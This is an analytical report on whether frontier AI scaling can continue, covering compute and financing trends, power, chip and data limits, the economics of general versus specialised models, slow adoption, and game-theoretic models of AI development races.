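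Events since 2025 have so far gone against the forecast. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on compute was tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling, both faster than the 2.2-fold annual growth that the forecast expected to slow. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years.

Funders also haven't always waited for results. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion to buy chips for Anthropic. They pay it out in about 16 stages, each of which depends on the delivery of equipment but doesn't require proof that customers will pay for what the equipment produces. The chip designer Broadcom agreed to cover most of the loss if Anthropic stopped paying, so the deal doesn't show that investors would take the same risk alone.

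Edelman and Ho acknowledge that xAI built Colossus in 122 days instead of the typical two years, so a determined owner can evidently cut a data centre's lead time by more than three quarters. But xAI could buy the roughly 100,000 chips in Colossus from existing factories. The rule depends on new factories at $300 billion of investment, and nobody has built a new chip factory in four months.

Edelman and Ho list other ways around the delay. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, a government could fund everything at once, and better tests might show a model's value before it goes on sale. A developer could also keep training compute growing fivefold for another year or two by taking chips from other work. Edelman and Ho still expect a slowdown, but acknowledge that they have little evidence on how far extra money can shorten lead times.

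### Power, chips, data and latency

Even well-funded developers could not keep scaling if the inputs were unavailable. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined four physical limits: electric power, chip production, training data and latency, the delay as chips pass results to one another. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030.

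Nesov's trend would exceed this limit. He estimates that the 2028 system could train a model with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Two more years of growth at 3.55 times a year would bring that to about 6 × 10²⁹, three times what the 2024 study thought feasible. On these figures, limits on physical supply would end the trend at about the same time as the money ran short.

Delays in getting power have already changed some plans. In March 2026 Oracle and OpenAI dropped a proposal to expand the Abilene data center by about 600 megawatts. Tom's Hardware cites a report that electricity for the expansion was about a year away, by which time Nvidia would be selling a better generation of chips. Failed financing talks and a winter outage also contributed. OpenAI chose to put the capacity elsewhere rather than cancel it. Anthropic has similarly spread its construction across five sites, whose developers already had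 permits and grid connections.

OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of power across all its sites at the end of 2025. It forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If that means 12 gigawatts, its power supply would grow about 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold in 2024 and 2025. That would be a small slowdown, and newer chips do more computing with each watt.

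Chips may be the tighter limit over the next few years, because the leading developers are growing faster than the industry that supplies them. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the total computing power of the world's AI chips tripled in 2025. This difference is possible because other companies still use most of the chips. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the world's AI compute and both growth rates continue. Their share would rise by a third each year, doubling in two and a half years and passing 80 percent in five.

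From then on, their compute could grow no faster than world supply. To keep it growing fourfold a year, the whole industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. It doesn't predict that progress would stop, because even flat spending adds new chips to those already running.

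Signs of shortage have already appeared. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose about 30 percent in early 2026. Memory made up 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52 percent in early 2024. This fits Dean's 2025 forecast that high-bandwidth memory would hold back production. Higher prices should encourage memory makers to expand, but new factories take years to build.

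Data is harder to judge because the leading companies seldom disclose what they train on. Nesov calculated that making the best use of his 2028 system would require 1,400 trillion tokens of text. Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, whose developers published figures in 2025, used 36 trillion and 40 trillion respectively. Experiments on repeated data suggest that up to five passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, and that up to 15 are still somewhat useful. Even with 100 trillion tokens of text, reaching 1,400 trillion would take 14 passes, which Nesov thought would probably not work very well.

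Developers can get around a text shortage if other kinds of training can replace training on more text. Reinforcement learning needs problems with checkable answers, but a model can generate its own attempts at them. Nesov worried in 2025 that this mostly brings out abilities a model already has. He cited an experiment in which models trained this way did better than the original models when given few attempts at each problem, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. The Epoch Capabilities Index has kept rising since then, so a shortage of text has not yet stopped progress, but the index can't show how much of the rise came from reinforcement learning.

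Latency matters because each training step has to finish before the next can start, so past a certain size, adding chips no longer makes a run finish sooner. In the 2024 study, this limit is well above those set by power and chips. Nesov estimated that the Abilene system could train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is a fiftieth of the study's estimate of what will be feasible by 2030, so latency is unlikely to limit training runs soon.

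### Ord's case that gains cost too much

Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, thinks people have misread the scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's compute to its errors in predicting text. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. Error is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, so a tenfold increase in compute removes only about 11 percent of the error.

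Developers have already paid for one such halving of prediction error, and Ord doubts they could afford more than one more. The weak point is that his figure shows how quickly costs rise but little about what the improvement is worth to customers, who don't buy lower prediction error for its own sake. Models became far more useful during that first halving, so a further small reduction might still be worth a great deal.

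Ord is also concerned about the shift towards inference. Training is a one-off cost that a developer can spread over millions of users, but improving answers by letting the model work longer adds a cost to every use. Ord estimates that replacing a tenfold increase in pre-training with longer inference makes each use about ten times as expensive. Suppose a much better model needed 10,000 times the pre-training of GPT-4 and could do an hour's work for $1. Reaching the same ability through inference alone would raise the cost of that hour's work to $10,000.

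Developers might avoid this problem by scaling reinforcement learning, since it also uses compute during training. Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from about 20 to 80 percent with 100 times more inference compute, but only from about 33 to 66 percent with 100 times more reinforcement learning compute. He concluded that developers would need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute.

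*How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Epoch AI's reply from February 2026, objects that the figure of 10,000 relies on a few points from charts with no numbers on the compute axis. In a separate study of smaller training runs, an improved method of reinforcement learning gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as an older method. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the budget. These are good reasons to distrust the figure, though they don't provide a better one.

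Ord made his forecast in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, where readers questioned him about his essays. He expected perhaps a slight slowdown in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Developers could still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it cost as much as pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again. He thought scaling might then matter about half as much as before, unless someone found a new method that used compute well. The steady rise of the Epoch index through September 2026 is consistent with his forecast, because he expected most of the slowdown later. He also warned that scores on tests that ignore cost, such as METR's, might keep rising even as the cost of each result became excessive.

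### Whether AI work is getting cheaper or dearer

Ord tried to measure that cost in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps. Ord divided the price of having an agent complete a task by the time the task takes a person. If it costs $20 to have an agent complete a task that takes an engineer two hours, the agent's hourly cost is $10, however long the agent itself takes.

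Ord worked from a METR chart that showed how long a task each model could complete for a given amount of money. At first, spending more let a model complete longer tasks at a falling hourly cost. Beyond a point he calls the sweet spot, each extra dollar added less to the length of task a model could complete, until further spending added almost nothing.

A human engineer on the chart cost about $120 an hour. At the task lengths where each model was cheapest per hour, the cost ranged from $0.40 an hour for xAI's Grok 4 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. The models cost much more near the limit of what they could do. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour, GPT-5 about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half. At those prices, the models had only a 50 percent chance of success.

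Models that could handle longer tasks tended to cost more per hour. Ord took this as moderate evidence that METR's trend is partly due to growth in spending that can't continue, and that practical use will fall increasingly behind the trend. He acknowledged that the chart covered few models and that its prices for OpenAI's models were estimates that may have been several times too high. He also noted that he had not plotted cost against release date, so the chart does not show that hourly costs rise over time.

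*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, offers another explanation for rising bills. A task that takes a person twice as long should take an agent about twice as much compute, so the bill doubles along with the wage it replaces. The author suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models doing longer tasks at a similar fraction of human cost.

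This distinction is useful, but Ord's measure already allows for it because he divides cost by human time. If longer tasks were the only reason costs rose, his hourly costs would stay flat. The post's charts also use invented numbers to illustrate the idea, so they can't show which pattern real models followed. A reader suggested testing this by checking whether the cost of METR's tasks has been doubling faster than their length.

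In its February reply, Epoch AI objects instead that Ord compared models that were each among the best when they came out, and so missed how quickly the same level of capability becomes cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, but the total cost still fell to about a third in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability falls 5 to 10 times a year.

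The two findings can both be true, since Ord measured the price of the newest ability and Epoch AI measured how that price changes afterwards. Suppose a new ability first appears at ten times the cost of human work. If the price falls fivefold a year, AI becomes cheaper than human work after about 17 months. If it falls tenfold a year, that takes a year. Practical use would fall further behind, as Ord predicts, only if each new ability started at a higher multiple of human wages than the last.

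Research on prices over a longer period supports both points. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compiled a large dataset of the cost of running tests on AI models. They found that the price of achieving a given score had fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress in top scores had required more expensive models. Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Prices per token can mislead, however, because reasoning models use many more tokens on each task. In its February reply, Epoch AI gives this as a reason not to rely on its own earlier price data.

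Benchmarks may exaggerate the savings too. Small models trained to imitate larger ones often do well on tests but are less reliable elsewhere, and models below a certain size probably can't be capable general agents. A business that wants an agent for long and varied work may therefore see prices fall more slowly than test results suggest.

Shortages could raise prices for a while. In 2026 Epoch AI judged that a shortage of compute was probably near for agents, which must keep a lot of text in memory as they work. It expected the best models to cost more for those willing to pay, and everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper ones.

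## The view that buyers will not want general-purpose AI

Some people expect AI to keep improving and selling, yet think most buyers will choose cheaper systems built for particular jobs. If they are right, AI could keep attracting money while little of it goes towards general-purpose AI.

This view rests on an old question about what a government or business would want to do with general AI that it couldn't do more easily with something narrower. A general AI project will also usually look more likely to fail. On this reasoning, firms and governments might fund some basic research into general AI as a long shot, but only a start-up founded to build it would stake its future on the result.

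Sceptics question the usual claim that the incentives to build general AI are immense. They point out that narrow systems already do valuable work, such as screening tissue samples for cancer and predicting how proteins fold. In both jobs, developers can check whether an answer is right. But nobody has a list of every cognitive task people care about, and for some tasks, such as ethical judgment, nobody can define success clearly. Developers would struggle to train a system for a goal they can't define, and buyers would struggle to tell whether it worked.

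Large language models have weakened the part of this objection that concerns training. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next word, and it could then translate, correct spelling, write stories and play some chess. The part about buyers is still persuasive. A hospital paying for cancer screening wants evidence that the system screens well for cancer, which a high average score on a thousand other tasks doesn't provide.

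Some jobs are also hard to do with only narrow knowledge. To invest well, a system might have to notice a hidden bubble in property derivatives, then persuade a client who would rather not believe it. That takes some knowledge of banking, law and human nature. A buyer who wanted a narrow investment tool could end up needing a fairly general one.

### Drexler's case for services

The Oxford researcher Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, made the fullest case that general AI would have little practical value. His argument runs roughly as follows:

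1. People value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem.
2. No single service needs every ability an AI system could have.
3. Meeting demand for new services requires a way of developing new systems, and developers can automate that work step by step.
4. A collection of services that includes developing further services could therefore grow to cover every task. One of its services could be to coordinate the rest behind a single interface.
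5. A unified agent that improves itself would add nothing to such a collection. It would also be harder and riskier to build, because it would take conceptual breakthroughs.

Eric Drexler concludes in *Reframing Superintelligence* that general agents "offer no compelling value". Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, a blog post about the report, compares his idea to the history of machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately.

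Most of the argument depends on the fourth step. Drexler defines a comprehensive set of services as one that can do whatever a general agent could, so by definition the agent would add nothing. The definition leaves open whether a coordinated collection of services would be as cheap and as easy to build as a single system. That seemed plausible in 2019, when the best programs for translation and for playing Go had little in common.

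Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. After large language models arrived, he acknowledged that a single general technology could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He accepted that this significantly weakened his claim that general systems are needlessly complex, though he didn't think it was decisive. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had assumed. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unified agent would be more valuable than an equally capable combination of specialised systems.

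He also noticed that generality makes specialisation easier. A developer can adapt a general model to a particular role with extra training, or just with written instructions. People who buy specialised products made this way are therefore also helping to pay for the general model.

### Wanting a general system and wanting an autonomous one

Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, while autonomy is how far it acts without a person approving each step. A program that trades shares in a fraction of a second is highly autonomous but narrow. A chatbot that answers questions on almost any subject and leaves the user to act on the answers is general but has little autonomy.

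Drexler mainly argues against autonomy. He thinks nobody needs an agent that pursues its own goals in the world and modifies itself. A buyer could agree with him and still want one model that can do most cognitive work on request.

Others think buyers will want autonomy as well. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* compares tool AIs, which give people information to act on, with agent AIs, which act for themselves. Branwen's economic argument is that people slow a fast system down. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed.

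People also make mistakes. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, the human partner at first contributed a great deal. From around 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. Branwen adds that users care more about the result than the advice. A driver asks for directions to get somewhere, and would rather not drive at all.

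Branwen also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up. It can also answer without taking any other action, so given enough data to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well as a tool. One reply is that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict fixed data, which involves no action. In that case, most of any agent's intelligence would come from a tool-like model inside it. Demand for agents could still be strong, but their advantage in intelligence would be smaller than Branwen suggests.

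Slate Star Codex accepts much of Drexler's picture but questions why there would be no pressure to build agents if they were more effective. Companies do seem to feel that pressure. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, attributes this pressure to ordinary business sense, since users want AI that acts on its own.

Buyers can want autonomy without wanting generality, though. Two of Branwen's best examples, share trading and military drones, are narrow. Buyers want both when a job mixes many kinds of work. Even comparison shopping involves searching, reading reviews, working out which features matter and revising the list of candidates. The longer a system works unattended, the more varied its steps are likely to be. A buyer then has to decide whether to use one broad model for all of them or several small ones.

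### Small models inside agents

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from Nvidia researchers, argues for using small models in AI agents. It defines a small language model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user's agent. In 2025, that meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the numbers a developer adjusts in training.

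The paper argues that an agent uses only a narrow part of what a large model can do. Much of the agent's work is repetitive, such as extracting a date from a document or calling another program in exactly the right format. A model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. Adapting a small model to a new task takes only a few hours of computing on specialised chips, so a developer can add or fix a behaviour overnight.

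A firm could make the change gradually. It would record the requests its agent sends to a large model, remove private information and group the requests that recur. It would then fine-tune a small model for each group by training it further on examples of that task. Between 10,000 and 100,000 examples are usually enough. The firm would keep the large model for open-ended conversation and difficult reasoning. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey from later that year, recommends a similar division, with small models as the default and large ones as a fallback.

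The evidence that small models are capable enough is encouraging but limited. One model with 8 billion parameters beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, leading models of the time, at calling other programs. Another, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on common-sense reasoning and writing code, and ran about 15 times faster. But these tests measured each skill separately, and an agent has to use many skills in a row without a serious mistake.

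Small differences in reliability add up over a long job. If a job has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish about 61 percent of jobs correctly, while one that is right 99.9 percent of the time will finish 95 percent. If the weaker model costs 5 cents a job and the stronger one $1.05, the stronger one is the better buy if a failed job costs more than about $2.90 to fix.

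This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody catches them along the way. The position paper would also dispute that the small model must be less reliable, because training on a single output format can reduce formatting mistakes. Still, the example shows that a cheap model is "good enough" only if it is good enough for the whole job, including the cost of its failures. Buyers have little reason to pay for the strongest model when mistakes are cheap to fix, but may want it even for routine work when mistakes are expensive.

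In 2025 most buyers had not switched to small, specialised models. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* acknowledges that new agents were still sending their requests to a single general model. It attributes this to the money already invested in serving large models, the habit of judging small models by general tests, and their lack of publicity. These are plausible reasons for a delay, but developers may also have found one capable model easier to work with than a dozen specialised ones. A useful test would be how buyers divide their requests once setting up a small model has become routine.

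### Where the cheaper choice changes

The main economic reply to the case for specialised systems is that one general model can spread its cost over many uses. An invented example shows when this reply holds. Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to develop and 2.1 cents per request to run. A specialised model costs 0.1 cents per request to run, but each job needs its own model, which costs $100,000 for data, training, testing and setup. Each job involves a million requests.

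| Number of different jobs | One general model | A specialised model for each job |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1.02 billion | $0.10 billion |
| 12,500 | $1.26 billion | $1.26 billion |
| 100,000 | $3.10 billion | $10.10 billion |

The choice flips at 12,500 jobs. For each job, the general model avoids $100,000 in set-up costs but adds $20,000 in running costs, a net saving of $80,000. It takes 12,500 such savings to repay the $1 billion. More generally,

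number of jobs at which the choice flips = D ÷ (S − q × d),

where D is the cost of developing the general model, S is the cost of setting up one specialised model, q is the number of requests per job, and d is the difference in running cost per request.

If q × d is larger than S, the general model costs more than specialised ones, however many jobs there are. With these numbers, that happens when each job brings in more than 5 million requests. It is therefore often cheapest to use specialised models for a few very busy jobs and a general model for the many occasional ones. Computer makers made a similar compromise when they gave graphics its own chips.

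Specialised models could also hurt the developer of a general model without replacing that model. At 12,500 jobs, the developer needs to charge 10.1 cents per request to break even, of which 2.1 cents pays for running the model and 8 cents goes towards the $1 billion. If specialised models take over the jobs with the most requests, fewer requests are left to cover the $1 billion. The developer must then either raise its price, which drives away more jobs, or accept a loss and find someone else to fund the next model.

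The cost of a specialised model is easy to underestimate. A server that does only one job may stand idle for much of the day, while one running a general model can fill the gaps with other customers' requests. A firm that runs its own models also needs staff to maintain them. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* accepts that these costs could cancel the savings, and says "the jury is still out". It expects better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to favour small models over time. In the example, halving the set-up cost to $50,000 would raise the flip point from 12,500 jobs to about 33,000.

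### Tests in programming contests

Programming contests are a good way to compare general and specialised systems, because a computer can check the answers. In 2024 OpenAI entered a specialised system, o1-ioi, in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1-ioi with o1, the general model it was based on, and with o3, a later general model.

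OpenAI made o1-ioi by training o1 further on hard programming problems and adding a hand-designed procedure for the contest. The procedure split each problem into its scored parts and produced 10,000 candidate programs for each part. It then grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test data, ranked the groups, and chose up to 50 programs per problem to submit.

Specialisation helped. On Codeforces, a contest website that rates its competitors, o1 had a rating of 1,673. The extra training raised that to 1,807, and the full procedure raised it to 2,214, which put o1-ioi ahead of 98 percent of competitors. But an early version of o3 reached 2,724 without any procedure designed for contests.

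The IOI results show the same pattern. Under contest rules, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. OpenAI later had o3 write about 1,000 programs for each of the same six problems, and simply submitted the 50 that had taken the most computing to produce. o3 scored 396, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. It had also learned on its own to write slow but dependable programs and use them to check its faster ones.

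The comparison between o1-ioi and o3 shows that an advantage gained by specialising can be short-lived. A buyer who had paid for the equivalent of o1-ioi would soon have had a worse system than the next general model. The comparison does not show whether specialisation had stopped helping, because o3 came later and had far more training. To test that, OpenAI would have had to specialise o3 in the same way.

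Later work combines the two approaches. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 IOI problems with gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. The specialised part was their method for using the model to generate programs, group them and choose among them.

Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, also specialised the models themselves. They trained a small model, Nano, and a large one, Ultra, on worked solutions to 22,000 contest problems. Ultra uses about 18 times as many parameters as Nano for each word it produces. These are the percentages that each version scored with a single attempt at each problem, next to GLM 5.2, a general model from another developer:

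| Model | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 (university contest) | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, before specialising | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Nano, specialised | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Ultra, before specialising | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| Ultra, specialised | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |
| GLM 5.2 | 66.0 | 65.7 | 83.8 |

Specialisation brought the small model almost level with its much larger relative, which is good evidence for the economic case for small models. But GLM 5.2 still beat every specialised version in this comparison. Contests also favour specialisation more than most work does, because they have thousands of past problems to train on and their answers are easy to check.

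The small model also needed a general model as its teacher. Ficek and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write the 1.2 million solutions that Nano learned from. This is a form of distillation, so even a market of mostly specialised models would depend on someone training general ones.

The best results came from specialising a large model and giving it many attempts. Ficek and colleagues adapted Ultra for the 2026 contest and let it revise its programs in response to their scores. It got 535 points out of 600, ahead of the best human contestant's 498. The run followed the contest's time and submission limits, but the organisers didn't supervise it. A buyer who needs the best possible performance on one task may therefore want both a general model and specialisation, which cost more together than either does alone.

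### Slow adoption

General AI might also earn little because firms take a long time to use it well. In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that electricity, computers and the internet took decades to spread through the economy, and they expect the same of AI. Even with a better model, firms still need products that suit their work, trained staff, reorganised jobs, and laws and customs that permit the new way of working.

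They accept that AI capabilities can be general, but think developers have to make AI useful one field at a time. Their example from 2025 is that nobody had released a useful AI agent for booking travel, though the task is trivial for a person. In some fields the limit is what society allows. However capable a system is, it can't take over a medical researcher's whole job if people won't let it run large experiments on patients.

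Slow adoption matters because developers have to pay for the next model long before the last one has spread through the economy. If a system will eventually earn $100 billion a year and adoption grows evenly over 20 years, it earns $25 billion in its fifth year. If adoption takes only five years, it earns the full $100 billion that year. The system is very valuable either way, but slower adoption may not bring in enough money to fund a successor.

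Competition makes slow adoption more costly for developers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that knowledge of how to build AI spreads quickly, and estimate that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones in 2025. If buyers take years to adopt a new capability and rivals take months to copy it, the first developer to offer it has little time to charge extra.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people will move to other tasks as AI makes some kinds of work cheap, so the value of what AI can do will fall as it spreads. Estimates that take today's wages as the size of the market could therefore be too high, because a system that does half of today's work might bring in far less than half of today's wages.

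The argument is weakest where a firm can adopt AI without changing much else. Software companies can often start using a new model within days, and AI developers can use their own models in research without waiting for customers. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could be wrong about AI systems speeding up their own development. Such a speedup might bring sudden changes even if most of the economy adopted AI slowly. METR's redacted study of AI progress at Anthropic is early evidence of such a speedup.

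They are also extremely sceptical that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers, which makes their argument easier to test. It would be strong evidence against their argument if, within a year or two, firms in many industries gave whole jobs to the same general agent with little reorganisation, and kept using it after checking the results. Growth in total AI revenue would be weaker evidence, since it could come from millions of people paying for modest help with the jobs they already do.

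## The view that general AI will be pursued whoever pays

Slow adoption and cheap specialised systems would matter less if the funders of general AI didn't need to earn their money back from customers. A company may keep spending because it fears what a rival would do with a lead. A founder who believes in the goal may have enough votes to pursue it over shareholders' objections, and a government may treat general AI as a matter of national security.

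This view holds only if someone wants general AI for reasons other than sales and can find the money to pursue it. There is good evidence that people with such motives exist, but much less evidence that they could pay for scaling without ordinary customers and investors.

### Executives who fear building too little

In July 2024 an analyst asked Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, whether the industry was about to build too many data centres. Pichai answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He gave the fairly conventional reasons that data centres last a long time and that Google could use any spare capacity in its other businesses (Alphabet, 2024).

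Alphabet's capital expenditure was $13 billion in the quarter he was discussing. TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (2026) reports that it reached $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that the company planned another significant increase in 2027. Pichai has therefore acted on what he said. But revenue from Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and AI tools, also doubled in a year to $30.7 billion. Because customers were paying that much more, Alphabet's spending isn't evidence of what it would do without them.

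Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta, is a better example of conviction. In September 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but he thought it riskier to build too slowly if superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people, proved possible within three years. Meta had recently committed to spending at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028, though Fortune (2025) noted that this included new hires and other business costs as well as data centres.

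In Cheeky Pint's podcast *Muse Wonder* (October 2026), Zuckerberg recalled preparing at the end of 2025 to spend $100 billion or $200 billion before seeing the models the money was meant to support. Meta's finance chief had warned more than once that failure would be enormously expensive, according to NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg Took $200 Billion AI Bet Before Knowing It Would Work*, and the head of its AI work could not promise success. Zuckerberg told this story on the day Meta released a model it was proud of, which may have made the gamble sound bolder. Still, existing demand for Meta's AI doesn't easily explain such a commitment.

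Meta could pursue general AI because it could fund the work with the money its customers spend on advertising. "We have the capital from our business," Zuckerberg wrote in a July 2025 post quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2025). Reece added that Zuckerberg could move so quickly because he "runs the whole show".

### Conviction still needs outside money

Zuckerberg controls Meta but still depends partly on investors. Meta expected capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, and *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that AI spending was squeezing its profit and free cash flow. In October Meta announced a new class of shares without votes. It said these would keep Zuckerberg in charge, and that it could also use them to raise capital and pay for takeovers, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta Touts AI Progress While Escalating Its Bet On The Market*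 (2026). Such shares let a founder raise money without losing control, provided investors are willing to buy them.

Even Alphabet, one of the world's richest companies, already depends on outside money. Its spending in the third quarter of 2026, which included a European Union fine, exceeded the cash from its businesses by $9.1 billion. It sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares that quarter. Its share price then fell by as much as 13 percent, cutting its market value by about $500 billion, as Subhani (2026) reported in *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising*. These figures don't show how much more lenders will provide.

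A developer with no older business to draw on has less freedom to spend ahead of revenue. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, was holding back on buying compute. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it could in theory support $1 trillion of spending on data centres. But Amodei said that if he committed that much and revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Anthropic has to order capacity one or two years ahead, so misjudging growth by a single year would be enough to bankrupt it.

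Amodei's caution is strong evidence against the simplest version of this view, that belief in general AI is enough to sustain investment. His company exists to build advanced AI, yet he limits his orders based on what customers might pay.

### Why rivals keep going

Subhani describes the spending as a game of chicken that nobody can quit. The comparison is slightly off, because a driver in chicken who is certain the other won't swerve does best to swerve himself. By that logic, the weaker companies ought to drop out. The situation in race models is harder, because each competitor gains by going faster even though all of them would be better off going slower.

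The best-known early model is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2013), from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses its level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

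A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and all have chosen the same safety level. One team then considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

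1. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ.
2. Winning rather than losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ.
3. The team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*.
4. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure is above 1.

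Here are the results when μ is 1, so that abandoning all precautions is worth as much as the largest possible difference in capability:

| Teams | Enmity | Safety level chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% |

If the two teams with enmity 1 were both fully careful, each would have an even chance of a success worth 1, for an expected value of 0.5. They actually choose a lower safety level, which reduces the expected value to 0.25, because a team that expects its rival to be careful gains ε by cutting its own safety and loses only ε/2.

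The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their capabilities. With the same two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team learns its own capability, or if both teams' capabilities are public. AI companies publish test scores for their models, so their situation is probably closer to the public case than to complete ignorance.

This model has no customers, and enmity alone can drive the race, so it illustrates strategic demand well. But Armstrong and colleagues also left out budgets. They explain why teams that can already afford to compete would take risks to win, but not how those teams got their money.

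### A model of speed

In November 2026 the economist Li Gan published a model in which companies choose how fast to go. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) covers a "takeoff period". It begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. His main assumptions are:

- Three companies compete, and each one's computing power doubles every six months.
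- Each company chooses what share of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.
- Four times as much research compute doubles the pace of progress. Research also speeds up as AI improves, becoming ten times as fast by the end of the period for the same compute.
- Companies that finish earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize. A year's lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.
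- A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. At full speed its probability is 75 percent, an illustrative figure that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

He then compared a race with a common rule that sets the same research share for every company:

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
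| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Even a research share of 0.06 percent is enough, because compute keeps doubling and grows almost 2,900-fold over 69 months.

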